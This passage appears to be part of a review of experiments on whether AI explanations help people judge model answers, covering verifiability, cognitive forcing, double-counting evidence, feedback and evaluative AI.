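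A smaller experiment with 27 students and the same kind of puzzle measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the model's answer, then barely changed, to 48.8%, when they saw a written explanation or a heat map. Their confidence rose only at this last step.

### What a reader can check

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each sentence of an explanation with the argument and see whether the conclusion follows. Participants in most of the other experiments could not do this. Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions required specialist knowledge that few readers had, and Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unlikely to be able to check the answers.

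In Marusich and colleagues' tasks, even an expert could not have told from the profile whether the prediction was right. A well-educated manager probably earns a high income, but some don't, so the explanation of a wrong prediction may be reasonable and contain no mistake for the reader to find.

But explanations do not seem to help just because people can check them. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, yet written explanations did not help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into shapes and positions takes extra effort. The explanations may also have been worse, since Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes and the researchers had to supply the numbers. Bansal and colleagues' explanations did not significantly help with LSAT questions either.

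Another difference is that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every option, not just the one it chose. When the model chose wrongly, its explanation still covered the right answer. This resembles the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study and might have helped for the same reason. However, giving reasons for two answers did not significantly help in Bansal and colleagues' study. ChatGPT-5's explanations may instead have helped because they were more informative. An experiment could test these possibilities by giving everyone the same questions and varying only whether the explanation covers one option or all of them, and whether the reader can see the passage it refers to.

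Contradictions and invented details in an explanation are easier to notice than missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image, a short scenario and a model's step-by-step moral judgment of it. They planted one kind of error in some of the explanations. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step, compared with 15.5% of those with no planted error. A contradiction is visible in the text and an invented detail conflicts with the image or the scenario, but to notice a missing step the reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the reasoning that models produce on their own. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors, but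 had almost no effect on how much they said they trusted the model.

The layout of the reasoning can also affect how well people judge it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logical questions. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text. They were also more likely to think correct reasoning was wrong when it was in the formats they preferred.

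Designers can make an answer easier to check by showing its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could always click to see two documents that the system had based its verdict on. They most often named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but still consulted them if the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A fluent explanation can therefore discourage people from checking the evidence, especially if its flaws are hard to see.

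## Why do explanations often fail to help, and when do they succeed?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) proves that an ideal reasoner who knows a model's input and output gains no information from an explanation that software computes from them. If such explanations help real people, it must be because people have limited time, attention or knowledge. Researchers disagree about which of these limits matters most, and therefore about what makes an explanation useful.

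### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Suppose a loan officer has an applicant's file and the model's score, and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. She is an ideal reasoner if she knows how often every combination of file, score and repayment occurs, and always makes the decision with the best expected result. The bank then also gives her SHAP values for the score. The proof that they add nothing has four steps:

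1. The software computes the explanation from the file and the score alone, so the same file and score always produce the same explanation.
2. The explanation would therefore be the same whether or not this applicant is going to repay.
3. Evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely under one possibility than under another. If *x* is the file, *ŷ* the score, *z* the explanation and *s* the fact of repayment or default, Bayes' rule gives

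$$P(s \mid x,\hat y,z) = P(s \mid x,\hat y)\,\frac{P(z \mid x,\hat y,s)}{P(z \mid x,\hat y)} = P(s \mid x,\hat y)$$

because both probabilities in the fraction are 1.

4. Her beliefs stay the same, so her best decision and its expected result do too.

The same argument applies to the score if she has all the data that the model used, because the model computed the score from those data. The argument would imply that even an accurate recommendation is useless, yet people given recommendations do much better than people working alone. The proof therefore shows that the value of explanations depends on who reads them, not that explanations have no value.

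It also has an exception. If the model used a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the result gives her new information.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who could benefit from explanations. One takes in the information in the file only roughly, and an explanation may make it easier to extract what matters. The other has sound beliefs but doesn't always act on them, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation may help her judge when to accept the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how the data relate to the outcome or how reliable the model is gains nothing unless the explanation more or less states the answer, because she has no basis for judging the prediction or the reasons given for it.

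### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use the ideal reasoner as a yardstick and define three values:

- The theoretic value is the difference between the best possible result with the input data and the best possible result with only the base rates, such as the share of patients who are ill.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
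- The behavioural value is the difference an explanation actually makes when researchers give it to some people and not to others.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and there is little point in running the experiment.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with chest X-rays. A doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one always scores 0.5, a figure chosen for the demonstration. Ideal use of the data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. The baseline must therefore be about 0.5, which a doctor could get by never ordering a biopsy.

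The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the simulated doctors' decisions contained almost nothing useful. The researchers generated these decisions by applying a rule to the findings in radiology reports, so the figure is weak evidence about real doctors. The researchers also measured how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation without seeing the X-ray. Similar examples were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all of them fell far short of the full 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray. The example includes no behavioural value, since nobody tested the explanations on doctors.

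Guo and colleagues calculated behavioural values for two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so much of the gain may have come from people following a model that was far better at the task than they were. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked, and Guo and colleagues argue that checking this beforehand would have predicted the result. They already knew the result when they made this argument, so the check still needs to be tested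 on new experiments.

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, also criticizes such studies because researchers often tell participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. For example, a participant who believes every mistake counts equally will look like a poor decision-maker if the researchers count a missed disease as ten false alarms without telling participants.

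### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation lets a person and a model outperform either alone only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model only predicts that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

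Checkable answers are useful even when they are mostly wrong. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person can always tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and solves the other cases herself, with accuracy *h*. Her overall accuracy is

$$A = a + (1-a)\,h$$

which can't be lower than *a* or *h*. In Fok and Weld's example, the person is right 80% of the time and the model only 10%, and together they reach 82%. If both were right 80% of the time, they would reach 96%.

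Few explanations let readers check whether a model's answer is correct. When a model gives Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that states it, readers can confirm the answer from that sentence. But when a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, readers have to read the rest of the review to learn that the reviewer hated the film. No explanation can let readers verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

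Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests by whether the explanation let people verify the model's recommendation. In all five tests where it did, people with explanations did better than either people alone or the model alone. In 21 of the other 24 tests, they did not. In the remaining three, people with explanations did better, but so did people who saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so hindsight may have influenced their judgment.

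On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A correct route through the maze is just as useful if the model found the exit another way and drew the route afterwards. A complete list of a large model's weights is perfectly faithful, but it gives a doctor no practical way to check a diagnosis. An auditor looking for discrimination does need a faithful explanation, because she wants to know how the model reached its answer.

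Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a closely related idea, that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If they do, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

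In five studies, 731 people tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

On small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were tedious to follow. People given written directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people given no explanation, and more than people given highlighted routes. Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

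In one small variation, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version followed a wrong answer. Each of them saw only three wrong answers, so the result covers about 45 decisions. The design would also be hard to use in a real system, because an AI that could mark its mistakes could correct them.

The maze tasks show that people will use an explanation that saves them work. But these tasks were an unusually favourable case, because the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible fault. Language models often support wrong answers with arguments whose faults a lay reader can't see.

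Guo and colleagues also object that verification isn't the only way to help. A notice that a model is often wrong about blurred X-rays doesn't verify a diagnosis, but it helps a doctor decide when to rely on her own judgment.

### Making people think first

Explanations may also fail because people don't study them at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is, and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They tried to counter this with "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept advice.

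The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these were also warned when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion. The table shows the results for picking out the ingredient.

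| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first cut over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and accuracy on those meals rose from 8% to 27%, which should have added almost 5 points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen, from roughly 72% to 67%. People who had to think first also rejected more good advice. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice.

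Fok and Weld argue against treating lower over-reliance as a goal in itself. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, following the model is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. A study that counts each such case as over-reliance treats a good strategy as a mistake because of an unlucky outcome.

Forcing also made the system slightly less pleasant to use. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted these designs less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might pick the one that leads to the most over-reliance.

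The benefit also depended on whether participants enjoy mental effort, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy mental effort. The share rose from 3% to 6% among the others, but this increase was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part of the task, which was picking out the ingredient.

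This experiment shows that forcing changes how people use advice, but not that it makes explanations useful. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so forcing might have worked just as well with the suggestion alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful person can go wrong by treating the model's opinion as independent of her own. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and then a blood test comes back positive. A positive result is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, so the chance rises to 80%. A model given the same test result also outputs 80%. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and arrives at 94%. If an operation makes sense only above 90%, she will operate when she shouldn't.

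Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model of this mistake, which psychologists call correlation neglect. They split the benefit of AI advice into two parts:

$$\text{benefit} = \bigl[\,v(H,A) - v(H)\,\bigr] - \text{penalty}$$

Here *v*(*H*) is how much the person's own information could improve decisions if she used it perfectly, and *v*(*H*, *A*) is the same measure for her information and the AI's combined. The term in brackets is the value the AI adds to what she knows, and the penalty is what she loses by combining the two badly. In the example the AI adds nothing, so any penalty leaves her worse off than she would be without the AI. An ideal reasoner combines information perfectly, so the penalty is zero and extra information can't hurt her.

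Whether an AI's advice helps depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. When the overlap is small, the advice improves decisions even if the person counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a much better AI helps. When the overlap is large, the best decisions always come from either the person or the AI deciding alone. In all three cases, a sufficiently good AI does best by itself unless people learn to use its advice better.

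This argument is theoretical, though Amin and colleagues cite studies in which people did neglect correlations, and one in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They model a single recommendation without an explanation, which could either reduce or increase double-counting. A doctor who reads that the model's estimate rests mainly on the blood test may realise that she has already allowed for the test, or she may take the statement as one more reason to believe the result.

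Shared mistakes are a related problem. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically that whether a human and an AI do better together than either does alone depends on their ability to spot and correct each other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which doctors who worked with a much more accurate AI corrected it less. Even doctors inclined to defer could work successfully with the AI if the two tended to make different mistakes.

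### Learning from feedback

People might also fail to benefit from explanations because they never find out when the model is wrong. A radiologist who uses the same system for a year may learn which of its heat maps to distrust, but participants in a typical experiment don't get that chance.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* examines this using the 74 studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. For the conditions with explanations, the table shows how much better or worse people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations.

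| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Combined effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how much to trust the AI. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is plausible but far from established. The positive figure rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. More importantly, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but also used a model about as accurate as its users, which makes it easier for people and the model together to outperform either alone. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other factors the meta-analysis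 had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But they say that only experiments can settle the question.

In a recent experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people received feedback after every case, but explanations still didn't significantly improve their accuracy. This gives some reason to doubt that feedback helps people benefit from explanations, but it doesn't refute the idea. The experiment had no group without feedback for comparison, and a short series of hard-to-predict cases may have been a poor basis for learning. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn little from feedback when outcomes are noisy or useful clues are missing. A convincing test would assign both explanations and feedback at random, and continue long enough for people to learn.

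### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that explanations often fail to help because decision support starts with a recommendation. He compares two imaginary friends, both with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against each option. Most decision support works like Bluster, but when Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster.

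Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". A system for doctors might narrow a patient's possible diseases to A and C, then show the evidence for and against whichever one the doctor wants to explore, rather than announce that the patient has A. Miller argues that this suits how experts think, since they tend to form a few hypotheses by intuition and then look for evidence about each. It also gives people no recommendation to fixate on. He intends it for important decisions that a person makes rarely enough to have time to explore, not for every use of AI. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing such systems on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as competing arguments.

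Explanations might also help if they cover the alternatives as well as the recommended answer. In Fok and Weld's maze example, an AI recommends the exit with the shortest route out of three. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't show that the recommendation is right, because another route might be shorter. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would let people check the answer. Two-sided explanations from language models might help for a similar reason, but there is still little evidence that they do.

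Tests of Miller's proposal have produced mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* found that showing evidence for each option reduced reliance on the AI and led to better decisions than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. But people still relied on evidence that was wrong or misleading, so they need to judge what the system presents even when it makes no recommendation.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The evidence was SHAP values, shown as bar charts and in words, and divided into points for and against. People in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the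 truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.15). With four estimates per person, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. About 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence every time. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned specific facts about the individuals, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that people may have handed over some of their thinking to the system, which Miller wanted to prevent.

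The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. According to Kornowicz, participants in the earlier one sorted house prices into three bands using six features, and saw some evidence from the start. His own participants faced 20 facts and saw no evidence until they asked for it. Neither experiment tested experts making the rare, important decisions that Miller had in mind.

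*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared five designs with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. The designs included no AI, recommendations with and without explanations, and evidence without a recommendation. The researchers measured how well people distinguished texts with the theme from texts without it, and separately measured bias, meaning how readily people said the theme was present. As the title indicates, comparing performance alone would have missed a difference in bias.

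*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested the idea on people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy less with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations. When the AI was right, people using evaluative AI had an accuracy of 82.0% and took a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 86.7% and 204 seconds for those given conventional explanations. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the study couldn't rule out a meaningful loss.

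If the loss of 4.7 points is real, whether evaluative AI is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, evaluative AI would have to raise accuracy by about 19 points in the cases where the AI is wrong to break even (0.8 × 4.7/0.2). If the AI is right 95% of the time, the gain in those cases would have to be about 89 points.
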